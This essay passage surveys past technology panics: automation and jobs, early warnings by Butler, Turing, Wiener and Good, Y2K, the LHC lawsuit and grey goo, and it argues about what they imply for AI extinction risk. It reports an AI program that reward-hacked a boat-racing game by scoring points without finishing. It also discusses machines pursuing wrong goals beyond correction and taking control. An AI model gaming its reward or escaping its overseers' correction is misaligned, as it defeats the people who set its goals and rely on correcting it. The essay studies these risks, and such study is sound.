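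Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964. Its members included Walter Reuther, to whom Wiener had written, and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. The commission reported in February 1966 that technology eliminates jobs, not work. Productivity growth had risen from about 2 percent a year before the war to about 3 percent after it, but the commission didn't think this was enough to explain the unemployment of the previous decade. It blamed weak spending in the economy as a whole. Unemployment was already below 4 percent when the report came out, after a large tax cut in 1964 and rising spending on the Vietnam War, and this supports the commission's diagnosis.

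The commission agreed with the alarmists that automation had hurt particular workers, industries and regions. It recommended a minimum income for every family and 500,000 public-service jobs for people who could not find work. Congress adopted neither proposal.

### Why total employment held up

Economists give several reasons why machines have not reduced the total number of jobs. One is that when a machine makes something cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers. The economist James Bessen found that machines in nineteenth-century America removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because people bought far more cloth. This job growth stops when people have as much of the product as they want. The share of American workers on farms, for example, fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent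 now.

People who spend less on cloth or food have more money for other things, which somebody has to provide. Machines rarely do every task in a job, and the tasks left to people can become more valuable. Employers also need people for new kinds of work. David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that had appeared since 1940.

Total employment figures don't show what happened to the people whom machines replaced. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed automatic telephone exchanges in many American cities, and thousands of young women lost their jobs as operators. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross traced them through the census. Women who grew up a few years later found other work, as secretaries or in restaurants, so employment among young women hardly changed. But the former operators were less likely to be working ten years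 later, and those who were working tended to have worse-paid jobs. If this pattern is typical, workers can be right to fear being replaced by a machine even if the economy recovers.

The economists' account also depends on there always being something people do better or more cheaply than machines. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, pointed out in the 1980s that this had not been true of horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because engines had taken over nearly all their work. Unlike horses, people own things, vote and can learn new trades. Still, a commenter on the Transformer article argued that AI could automate the sectors that used to absorb displaced workers. The record since 1800 can't settle this, because no machine in that period could do most kinds of mental work.

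### Butler, Čapek and Turing

In "Darwin among the Machines", published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines were developing much faster than animals had, and that people were breeding them by choosing the better ones. He thought people would eventually be to machines what dogs and horses are to people. He called for the destruction of every machine, but it is hard to tell how serious he was. Two years later he wrote in the same newspaper that machines were extensions of the human body. He developed both ideas in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its recent inventions. His argument assumes that machines will keep improving without limit, but his evidence came only from machines such as steam engines and clocks.

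Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. His robots are artificial people whom a factory assembles from a substance like living tissue and sells as cheap workers. They do all the work, governments use them as soldiers, and humans stop having children. The robots rebel only after a scientist makes some of them more human and capable of resentment. They kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The play combines fears about work and control, but it is a satire on greed and mass production.

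The mathematician Alan Turing made the prediction in earnest in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme. He asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. He thought they would soon overtake human abilities, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In another BBC talk that year, he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

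### Wiener and IBM

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how a machine could be dangerous without wanting anything for itself. He started from a draughts program by Samuel that could improve by studying its own games. Samuel reported that the program could beat him after 8 or 10 hours of play. Wiener concluded that a machine can find strategies its designer did not foresee.

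Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did. But they might understand it too late, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. If the machine had been given the wrong goal, nobody would be able to correct it in time. His examples were a bottle factory that maximises output until its owner is bankrupt, and a computer trained on war games that wins on points while the country is destroyed. He also thought the brain would remain better at some level of reasoning for a long time. In February 1964, a few weeks before he died, he said in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that machines would not learn more than people "for a long time, if ever". He called the idea of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people chose to leave everything to machines.

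In his reply to Wiener, published in *Science* in September 1960, Samuel denied that machines have a will. According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, he added that any intentions a machine seems to have are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. This doesn't answer Wiener's main worry, because Wiener agreed that people set the goal and feared they would choose it badly. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, later called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

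Samuel gave Burck a better argument. He said that to make a machine seem clever, its makers must first understand the task more deeply than the machine does, so they will stay in charge. He admitted that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

He was describing the programs of 1964 accurately. Engineers now train the large neural networks behind modern AI on examples instead of writing the rules they follow, and researchers can explain only parts of what these networks do. The method descends from experiments like the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise letters. Burck considered such experiments less productive than writing rules. The catastrophe Wiener warned of has not happened, but Samuel's main reason for thinking it impossible has turned out to be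 wrong.

### Good and Weizenbaum

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, argued that machine intelligence could increase rapidly. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

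This argument assumes that intelligence is the main obstacle to building better machines. If engineers also need factories, electricity and slow experiments, the explosion could be much more gradual. Good favoured building the machine and wrote that human survival depended on doing so soon. He thought someone would probably build it in the twentieth century. According to the writer James Barrat, Good suspected by 1998 that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

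In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, mostly by turning the user's remarks into questions. He worried about people's reactions to it rather than the program itself. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts how his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Some of his colleagues welcomed the prospect of automated therapy.

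In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not be given tasks that demand wisdom. A slide in the University of St Andrews lecture *What computers shouldn't do* lists his examples, including legal cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* notes that he accepted AI might be possible. He objected because he believed computers would always lack compassion and judgement, however well they calculated.

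John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", accused Weizenbaum of making extreme statements and then contradicting them, so that it was hard to tell what he believed. The accusation is in a draft review in the Stanford computer archive SAILDART (1976). Weizenbaum was mainly making a moral claim, so better computers can't prove him right or wrong. But he also expected people to confide in programs and trust them too readily, and the present use of chatbots for emotional support shows that he was right at least about the confiding.

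### Early warnings and false ones

Anslow treats the prophecies of Butler and Wiener as simple failures. *We've Been Here Before* (Komninou, 2026) is gentler, but also treats Wiener's dispute with IBM as a repeat of an old argument. On this view, more than seventy years of alarm about thinking machines came to nothing. The warnings can also be read as conditional predictions of what would happen once machines had certain abilities. Machines lacked those abilities until recently, so on this reading the warnings were early.

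A reader of the Pessimists Archive pointed out that a warning without a date is hard to call wrong. Several people did give dates, including some who weren't worried:

| Forecast | Due by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener (1949): automatic factories come into their own | 1969 | Did not happen by then |
| Herbert Simon (1957): a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
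| Wiener's friends (1960): a computer plays master-level chess | 1970 to 1985 | Happened in 1983 |
| Samuel (1964): business people discuss problems with computers almost as with staff | about 1984 | Became common in the 2020s |
| Good (1966): an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Did not happen by then |

Most of these forecasts were too early, whether or not the forecaster was afraid. Wiener expected automatic factories too soon, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Machines did not take over when computers became common, but Turing and Wiener had not predicted that when they wrote about losing control of machines. For most of the period no machine could plan, act in the world and outthink its operators across many subjects, so the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence of what such a machine would do.

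Wiener's reasoning can be checked against two cases where his conditions held on a small scale. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes before the staff stopped it. The software was faster than the people in charge of it, though it wasn't intelligent. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets, and scored higher than human players without finishing the race, which is close to Wiener's machine that wins on points. In both cases people noticed and could switch the system off, so the cases support his account of how things go wrong but not the idea that people will be unable to recover.

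People who say the warnings were early rather than wrong should specify which abilities would make them come true and what would go wrong, or no evidence could count against their claim. The best evidence would come from testing AI systems as they become more capable. If the systems depart from their makers' intentions less often, and people can still catch and correct the departures, Wiener's warning will look false even though its conditions were met. If the departures become more frequent or harder to detect, the warning was early. Engineers who took the warning seriously might also have prevented the harm, so researchers would need to compare systems that have safeguards with versions that don't.

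The useful evidence on jobs is the share of working-age people in work and the share of income that goes to wages, measured over a decade or more. Layoffs in one industry would not be enough evidence, because layoffs have accompanied new machines since the time of the croppers. If displaced workers find other jobs and wages keep up with output, the economists' account will have proved right again.

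The warnings about control from Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good largely developed one idea. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Good had worked with Turing. It would therefore be a mistake to count their warnings as separate false alarms or as independent agreement among experts.

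## Why technology panics fade

After the 1960s, most people stopped discussing Wiener's warning about machines, although nobody had shown that it was wrong. People also stopped worrying much about railway collisions, because signals and brakes had made them rare. So an alarm can fade without having been false. The value of a faded alarm as evidence depends on why it faded, and there are four common reasons.

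A panic may fade because the technology was harmless. In that case, the predicted harm doesn't appear even among people who took no precautions, including as they use the technology more. Passengers now travel at several times the speed that supposedly drove Victorians mad, without needing any new protection for their brains.

A panic may fade because people used laws, engineering or new habits to reduce a real harm. In that case, the harm is measurable before the change and smaller after it, and places that adopt the safeguard early improve early. For example, deaths from coupling American railway wagons fell sharply once companies fitted automatic couplers.

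Habituation means that people got used to the change, or that their children grew up with different values and never saw it as a loss. What the critics predicted happened and continues, but few people complain, and those who do are usually old enough to remember how things were. A reader commenting on Transformer argued that we accept an old invention "because it is normal to us", and that acceptance doesn't show the invention was harmless.

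A panic may also fade because attention has moved to something newer. Worry about the old subject then drops without any new evidence, and researchers who return to the question still disagree. Orben thinks panics about children's media usually end this way.

A panic can fade for several reasons at once. The fear of cars faded partly because driving became safer and partly because people got used to the deaths. In the 1920s, American cities held parades and put up monuments for children killed by cars. Engineers and lawmakers have since cut deaths per mile driven by more than 90 percent, but cars still kill more than 35,000 Americans a year, and few people protest.

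### "The Doomers Were Right"

In *The doomers were right* (2025), the blogger algon33 replied to people like LeCun who compare fears about AI with old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander had attacked the logic of that comparison, but algon33 disputed its facts and claimed that the old critics had mostly been right. According to algon33, television and the internet made people worse at reading difficult books, coffee houses helped revolutionaries, machines put textile workers out of work, and books reduced memorising. algon33 also argued that critics were right about some social changes, such as their warning that easier divorce would lead to more divorces.

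algon33 concedes that the critics got many details wrong and missed the benefits. They tended to say that coffee houses would destroy society when they could have said that rebels would meet there. The changes were "worth it on net, in my view", algon33 writes, and adds that people in the past might have disagreed. We seldom recite poetry or sing together for entertainment, and children no longer roam alone. They would have minded this more than we do.

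Some of the examples are weak. algon33 offers no evidence that television damaged reading. Critics of the game Dungeons & Dragons said it would draw children into devil worship, and algon33 counts this as a correct prediction because players now happily choose devils and orcs as heroes. That is a much milder outcome than the critics feared. algon33 also chose which cases to include, as Anslow does. None of the critics in the essay's main examples predicted that humanity would die out, so the argument can at most restore credibility to warnings about social change and lost work.

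### Whose approval counts

A defender of the new technologies can reply that later approval is evidence, because later generations know things that Thamus and other critics could not. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reported in 2006 that suicide among women fell in American states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. This finding is a reason to approve of easier divorce that the early critics lacked, and it might have changed some of their minds.

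But approval is poor evidence when the change itself produced the approval. If a drug made everyone who took it content with taking it, unanimous approval would show only that the drug worked. A new medium affects tastes more mildly, but people who grew up with television learned to enjoy what television offers. We can therefore ask whether a later judgement rests on facts that the critics didn't have, or only on not missing what has gone. Approval of easier divorce rests partly on such facts, while our indifference to losing the practice of reciting Homer rests mostly on not missing it.

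The critics weren't neutral either, because older technologies had shaped their values in the same way. King Thamus prized memory partly because people in his world depended on it. People who have lived both with and without a technology can judge it better than either generation, which is one reason the experiments where people gave up Facebook for a few weeks are valuable.

Whose values we judge by matters less when every generation recognises the harm. A brakeman's death between two wagons was bad in 1890 and would be bad now. Changing values can explain why people stopped worrying about novels, but not why they stopped worrying about railway couplings. Loss of work falls in between. Later generations were content with the factory economy, but the croppers' poverty was bad by anyone's standards, and the people who were content were not the ones who had suffered from the change.

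### The year-2000 bug

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell whether the technology was harmless or people adapted to it. The best-known example is the year-2000, or "Y2K", bug. Early programmers stored years as two digits to save expensive memory, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900.

The economist Edward Yardeni (1998), in *Year 2000 Recession?*, took as his motto "Prepare for the worst. Hope for the best." Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a Senate committee on the Year 2000 computer problem, said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether it would be a "bump in the road" or set off a worldwide recession (quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, 1999). Others expected the end of civilisation because they thought microchips in lifts, aircraft and power stations might all fail together. Some people stored water and canned food.

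Governments and companies spent heavily on Y2K repairs. In November 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated American spending at $114 billion between 1995 and 2001, and by then it expected no damage to the economy (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says*). The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) estimated private spending worldwide at $200 billion, while a *Newsweek* journalist estimated worldwide spending at $500 billion.

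Very little went wrong on the night of the Y2K rollover. According to Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005), the worst reported failure in Australia and New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that stamped the wrong date. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found hundreds of problems, including late Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption.

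Countries that had prepared little for Y2K did about as well as the others. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 20 percent of Italians thought the problem serious. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. But National Geographic reports that Italy, Russia and South Korea had no more trouble than countries that spent heavily. Many small firms and schools had done nothing to prepare, and they also had few problems.

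#### The sceptic's case

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued before 2000 that the danger from the Y2K bug was exaggerated, and concluded afterwards that most of the money spent on it was wasted. The consultancy Gartner had expected about 35 percent of the failures to come in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so Quiggin thought the best forecast for 2000 was also no critical failures. He thought most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, making advance repairs only to the few systems that could not be allowed to stop.

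Quiggin attributed the spending to managers' fear of blame. A manager who recommended waiting would save some money if all went well but might lose his job if it didn't. Recommending that everything be checked protected him either way, because he could credit the checks if nothing went wrong. Fear of lawsuits strengthened this incentive, especially in the United States.

#### The case that people averted a disaster

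Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led consulting teams on the Y2K problem, thinks the danger was real. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, an essay about his lecture, presents the repairs as a model for dealing with AI. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks in one of its car factories to the last day of 1999. The security system shut down, and no one could get in or out. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility tried the same thing, and the computers shut down the reactor.

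Thomas says the latecomers benefited from work that others had paid for. Suppliers corrected their software for all their customers, and automatic tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code in 1996 to a few cents. The Cooperation Center found that Sweden spent 159 times as much as Bulgaria, even after adjusting for the number of automated systems in each country. Cheaper tools could explain much of that gap.

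Quiggin objects that this doesn't fit the official story, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't copy Italy and wait. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because once somebody has tested a type of valve, other owners of that valve don't need to. Not every country could have waited, since somebody had to develop the tools. Quiggin himself says that Italy worked on its critical systems, which is roughly what he recommended. So Italy's quiet New Year is good evidence that a cheaper programme would have been enough, but weak evidence that none was needed.

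The fear about microchips was the most clearly exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower.

#### Why the dispute continues

No government seriously studied whether the repairs were worth the cost. The comparisons between countries are also less reliable than they seem, because 32 governments, including Britain's and Australia's, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported some. Nobody could have hidden a national power cut, but smaller failures probably went unrecorded.

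Researchers could have run unrepaired copies of many systems past January 1, 2000, and recorded what failed and how long it took to fix. The people in charge of the repairs had little to gain from such a test. John Koskinen, who led the American Y2K effort, told Congress in early 2000 that he didn't know of anyone working on the problem who doubted that they had avoided a major risk (Newsday). These people knew the systems best, but they also had the most reason to think their work had mattered. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) mocked the situation in *The last word on Y2K* with a parable about a medieval town that hires rat preventers at great cost, sees no rats, and then complains about the bill.

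Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind. Programmers in large organisations remembered fixing real bugs, while small business owners remembered warnings to replace equipment or risk collapse. Both memories can be accurate. Some large systems that handled payments and records would probably have failed without repairs, and Quiggin agrees that critical systems needed them. But the danger to most small organisations, and from most chips, was exaggerated.

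### Sorting the earlier cases

| Fear | Main reason it faded | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Train speed will cause madness | Harmless | Trains became much faster and no such illness appeared |
| Trains will collide | Adaptation | Deaths fell as companies improved signals and brakes |
| Overhead wires will kill people | Adaptation | New York removed unsafe wires, though nobody counted the lives saved |
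| Writing will weaken memory | Habituation | Few people now learn long texts by heart, and few mind |
| Novels will give readers subversive ideas | Habituation | They did, and schools now assign novels |
| Radio thrillers will harm children | Attention moved | Parents turned to television before anyone settled the question |
| Violent games will make children aggressive | Mostly attention moved | The best tests found little effect, but researchers still disagree |
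| Machines will destroy the croppers' trade | Adaptation, too late for the croppers | The trade disappeared and later generations found other work |
| Computers will fail in 2000 | Adaptation and harmlessness | Engineers repaired critical systems, but most chips were never at risk |

These cases are not a random sample, so the number of rows for each reason is not an estimate of how often panics fade that way. Some cases could arguably be listed under a different reason.

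### The consequence for AI

People who bring up past panics usually want to conclude that we can relax about AI. But only the cases where the feared harm never happened support staying calm and doing nothing. A sceptic who cites them has to show that fears about AI are like the mistaken fear that train speeds would cause madness, rather than the justified fear of train collisions.

Past cases of adaptation are a reason for calm only if people have time to learn from failures and someone uses that time. A New Yorker who predicted in 1889 that the electric wires would become safe would have been right, but the wires became safe because other New Yorkers were alarmed. Parliament made better railway brakes compulsory only after the Armagh disaster.

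The first failures caused by the year-2000 bug did little damage. According to one story, a stock system at the British retailer Marks and Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because it read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. Engineers also knew exactly when the problem would occur, understood how to fix it, and could test their systems by setting the clocks forward. Researchers can test today's AI systems, but they have no equivalent way to see what a more capable one will do. Whether people will have time to learn from small AI failures may depend on whether the risk is social harm, job loss or extinction.

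Sceptics can fairly use the same case to warn that officials who write AI rules may over-prepare. The reason is the one Quiggin gave, that voters would blame them more readily for a disaster than for an unnecessary rule. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because they earn money by releasing products and lose it by waiting.

The fact that people get used to new technologies is no reason for calm. Our grandchildren may not mind if people confide mainly in chatbots. They may have good reasons, but we don't know them yet. Even if people eventually stop objecting to a harm, it is just as bad for those who suffer it first. A panic that ended because attention moved on, like the one over radio thrillers, isn't evidence for or against fears about AI.

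## Fear of extinction compared with fear of social harm

People who worry about AI often answer the argument from history by saying that nobody thought comics or trains would kill everyone. If they are right, the old panics are in a different reference class from warnings of human extinction, and even a long list of them is weak evidence about AI. But people did fear that some earlier technologies would cause extinction, and it isn't obvious that such fears call for different treatment.

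### Trains, electricity and nuclear power

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who thinks AI could cause human extinction, checked Guo's remark that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. She found a scare about railway madmen, but nobody who had proposed a way for trains to end the world. She also searched the internet many times and questioned a chatbot at length about electricity, but found only smaller fears, such as the alarm over New York's overhead wires. She found no credible claim that nuclear power stations would destroy the world either, although people feared accidents and some happened. She made an exception for nuclear weapons, which she thinks could have destroyed the world and still could.

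Hastings-Woodhouse expected this result and admitted that her search wasn't exhaustive. It could easily have missed a sermon or a provincial newspaper from 1840. But one counter-example would correct her, and Guo offered none. The Palladium article also supports her, since it found no popular fear of technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution.

Other technologies did make people fear extinction, including the weapons of the 1920s, particle colliders and nanotechnology.

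### The weapons of the 1920s

In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024), Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of Western fears about human extinction, describes an "extinction panic" after the First World War. He quotes Winston Churchill, who wrote in a September 1924 essay, "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", that humanity now had the tools to exterminate itself. Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a block of buildings. The novelist H. G. Wells predicted that new wars would end in extinction or in a degradation nobody could yet imagine. Some people also feared machines. After the play *R.U.R.* opened in Tokyo, the biologist Makoto Nishimura set out to build friendly robots that would protect humanity from unfriendly ones.

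Churchill and Wells feared that scientists would keep inventing deadlier weapons and that people were too violent not to use them. Experts did not agree about the danger, because nobody knew what physicists would be able to build. Harper quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in 1925 that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity. Harper leaves out that Haldane expected people to be taking holidays on the moon before they could use those forces. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945.

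Harper calls the episode an elite panic, stirred up by prominent people who feared for their position in a changing society. Most of his evidence comes from writers and politicians, so it can't show how many ordinary people shared the fear. He also warns that the resemblance between the 1920s and the 2020s doesn't mean today's fears are baseless.

The 1920s are an exception to the claim that past panics were never about extinction. But sceptics can't easily dismiss the fears of that decade as a false alarm, because the weapons Churchill imagined did arrive and thousands of them still exist. Harper partly credits our survival to people who acted on such fears. In 1925, less than a year after Churchill's essay, governments signed the Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical and biological weapons, and armies did not use poison gas on European battlefields in the Second World War.

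### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* identifies them as Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. The order in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) lists the three disasters they feared. The collider might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. It might also produce a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into the same matter, or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that could set off another runaway reaction.

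Wagner had raised a similar fear in 1999 about an earlier collider, the RHIC on Long Island. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes there were not credible. Wilczek and three colleagues then also examined strangelets in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They pointed out that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the Moon's surface for billions of years without destroying the Moon.

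CERN, the European laboratory that runs the LHC, asked five physicists to extend this argument. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the collider's energy had struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the whole experiment about a hundred thousand times on Earth alone.

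The argument from cosmic rays has a gap. Any black holes that cosmic rays produced would move fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while some of the collider's might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and his colleagues answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes, and those stars survive. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

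The judge dismissed the case in September 2008 without ruling on the physics. The United States had paid less than 10 percent of the construction cost and had no control over the machine, so the environmental law the plaintiffs relied on didn't apply. An appeal court agreed in 2010, adding that "speculative fear of future harm" gave Wagner no right to sue, according to the ruling reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). The collider was already running by then and has done no harm since.

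The fear that particle colliders would destroy the Earth is the best case for sceptics of AI extinction risk. Nearly all the experts rejected that fear, and they were right. But the physicists' main evidence was that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Researchers who want to reassure people about advanced AI have no comparable evidence from nature.

### Grey goo

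In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People who followed the subject called this the grey goo problem.

The warning reached a much wider public through Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology posed a new danger because they could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that small groups could use these technologies without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research.

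Experts disagreed about whether assemblers were possible. Physicists had persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might never work, but about ten years later, in 1999, he changed his mind when a physicist told him that molecular electronic circuits were now practical. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that no machine could pick up and place single atoms as Drexler imagined, because its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone could make such machines in the foreseeable future. Drexler said that year that manufacturing at this scale did not require free-roaming replicators.

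Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely" within 20 years, but nobody had made it by 2020. In an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project, Grady and Castro use his essay as an example of a predicted apocalypse that never happened, and note that *Wired* ran a calmer sequel eight years later.

Joy's essay is a fair example of a false alarm about grey goo, but Joy also warned that engineered diseases could cause mass death and that computers would be powerful enough by about 2030 for intelligent robots to replace humanity. That date has not yet passed. Sceptics who dismiss fears about AI by citing the whole essay as a false alarm are partly assuming their conclusion, because one of its warnings is about AI.

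### No second try

Only a few past technologies have raised fears of extinction, so those fears are a small reference class for warnings about AI. The next question is whether extinction differs from other harms in ways that should change how we respond.

People learned to run railways safely by studying crashes, but nobody could learn from an extinction in that way. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced this problem. Edward Teller had calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and the team had to settle the question on paper. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and that Teller later dismissed the possibility entirely.

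Extinction is worse than the same number of ordinary deaths. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how people plan for the future, points out that humanity survives even though everyone dies, because people die at different times and leave children behind. Extinction would end this continuity, along with all that people have inherited and might still do.

### Small probabilities

When the stakes are this high, a small chance of disaster is a reason to investigate. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues used the collider to show why such chances are easy to underestimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, began from the fact that experts who calculate a risk are giving the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. The full chance is

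P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if it does. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the published figure.

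Safety analyses sometimes contain mistakes. One analysis of the RHIC had about thirty steps, and if each had a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five physicists who reviewed the LHC, once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure is far smaller than the chance that he or his colleagues had made a mistake. Ord and colleagues thought that the LHC needed more study before it ran. Its safe operation since doesn't refute them, because it would almost certainly have run safely even if the risk had been one in a million.

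The same reasoning applies to Andreessen's claim that AI can't want to kill anyone because it is only mathematics and code. To use invented numbers, someone who is 95 percent sure that Andreessen is right, and who thinks there would be a one percent chance of extinction if he were wrong, should put the overall risk at one in 2,000 at least, or an expected four million deaths. A person can therefore find the argument convincing and still have reason to want safety research.

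Ord and his colleagues add that the adjustment works in both directions. Someone with an argument that AI will almost certainly kill everyone should also allow for a flaw in it, which will lower their estimate of the risk.

### What survivors can observe

No known warning of human extinction has come true so far, but this record is partly guaranteed, because nobody would have survived to record one that did. Warnings about comics or railways are different, because people would still be around to report the harm if they came true.

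Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, a form of selection bias. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, used it to criticise the argument that cosmic disasters must be rare because the Earth has lasted more than four billion years. Observers will always find themselves on a planet that has survived, however often planets are destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the fact that the Earth formed rather late in the history of the universe, because if disasters were frequent, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that such disasters strike a planet less than about once in a billion years, and put the yearly risk from colliders below one in a trillion. A critic replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the calculation contains a fundamental error and that the Earth's age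 supports no conclusion about the rate. Tegmark and Bostrom themselves said that their limit doesn't cover disasters that only new technology makes possible.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) generalised the point in *Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that anyone who estimates risks from past frequencies will systematically underestimate disasters that leave no observers.

Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He argues that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that we could hardly have had different evidence. Suppose humanity has built five technologies that might have killed everyone. If each had an even chance of doing so, our chance of surviving all five was about 3 percent; if each had a one percent chance, it was about 95 percent. On Thomas's reasoning, our survival is strong evidence that the risks were low.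 Another critic, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, has also come to think that simply counting past catastrophes is probably a sound method, while admitting that many clever people disagree.

The dispute is unresolved, but there is some evidence that doesn't depend on everyone having survived. If new technologies were often deadly enough to kill everyone, we would expect some of them to have killed half of humanity. Historians would know about such a disaster, and none has happened. This is a reason to think that most inventions are far from being able to cause extinction. It is less reassuring about a technology that might work harmlessly until it became powerful enough to take control.

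### Twenty harmless alarms

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen in the next case. If it has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). If a sceptic examined 20 past alarms and found that all were false, the rule would give a chance of 1/22, or about 4.5 percent, that the next one is real.

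The rule never gives a probability of zero because it starts by treating every possible rate of harm as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary harmless case to the real ones. A 4.5 percent chance that a new toy will spoil children's grammar is nothing to worry about, but the same chance that a new machine will kill eight billion people is an expected loss of about 360 million lives.

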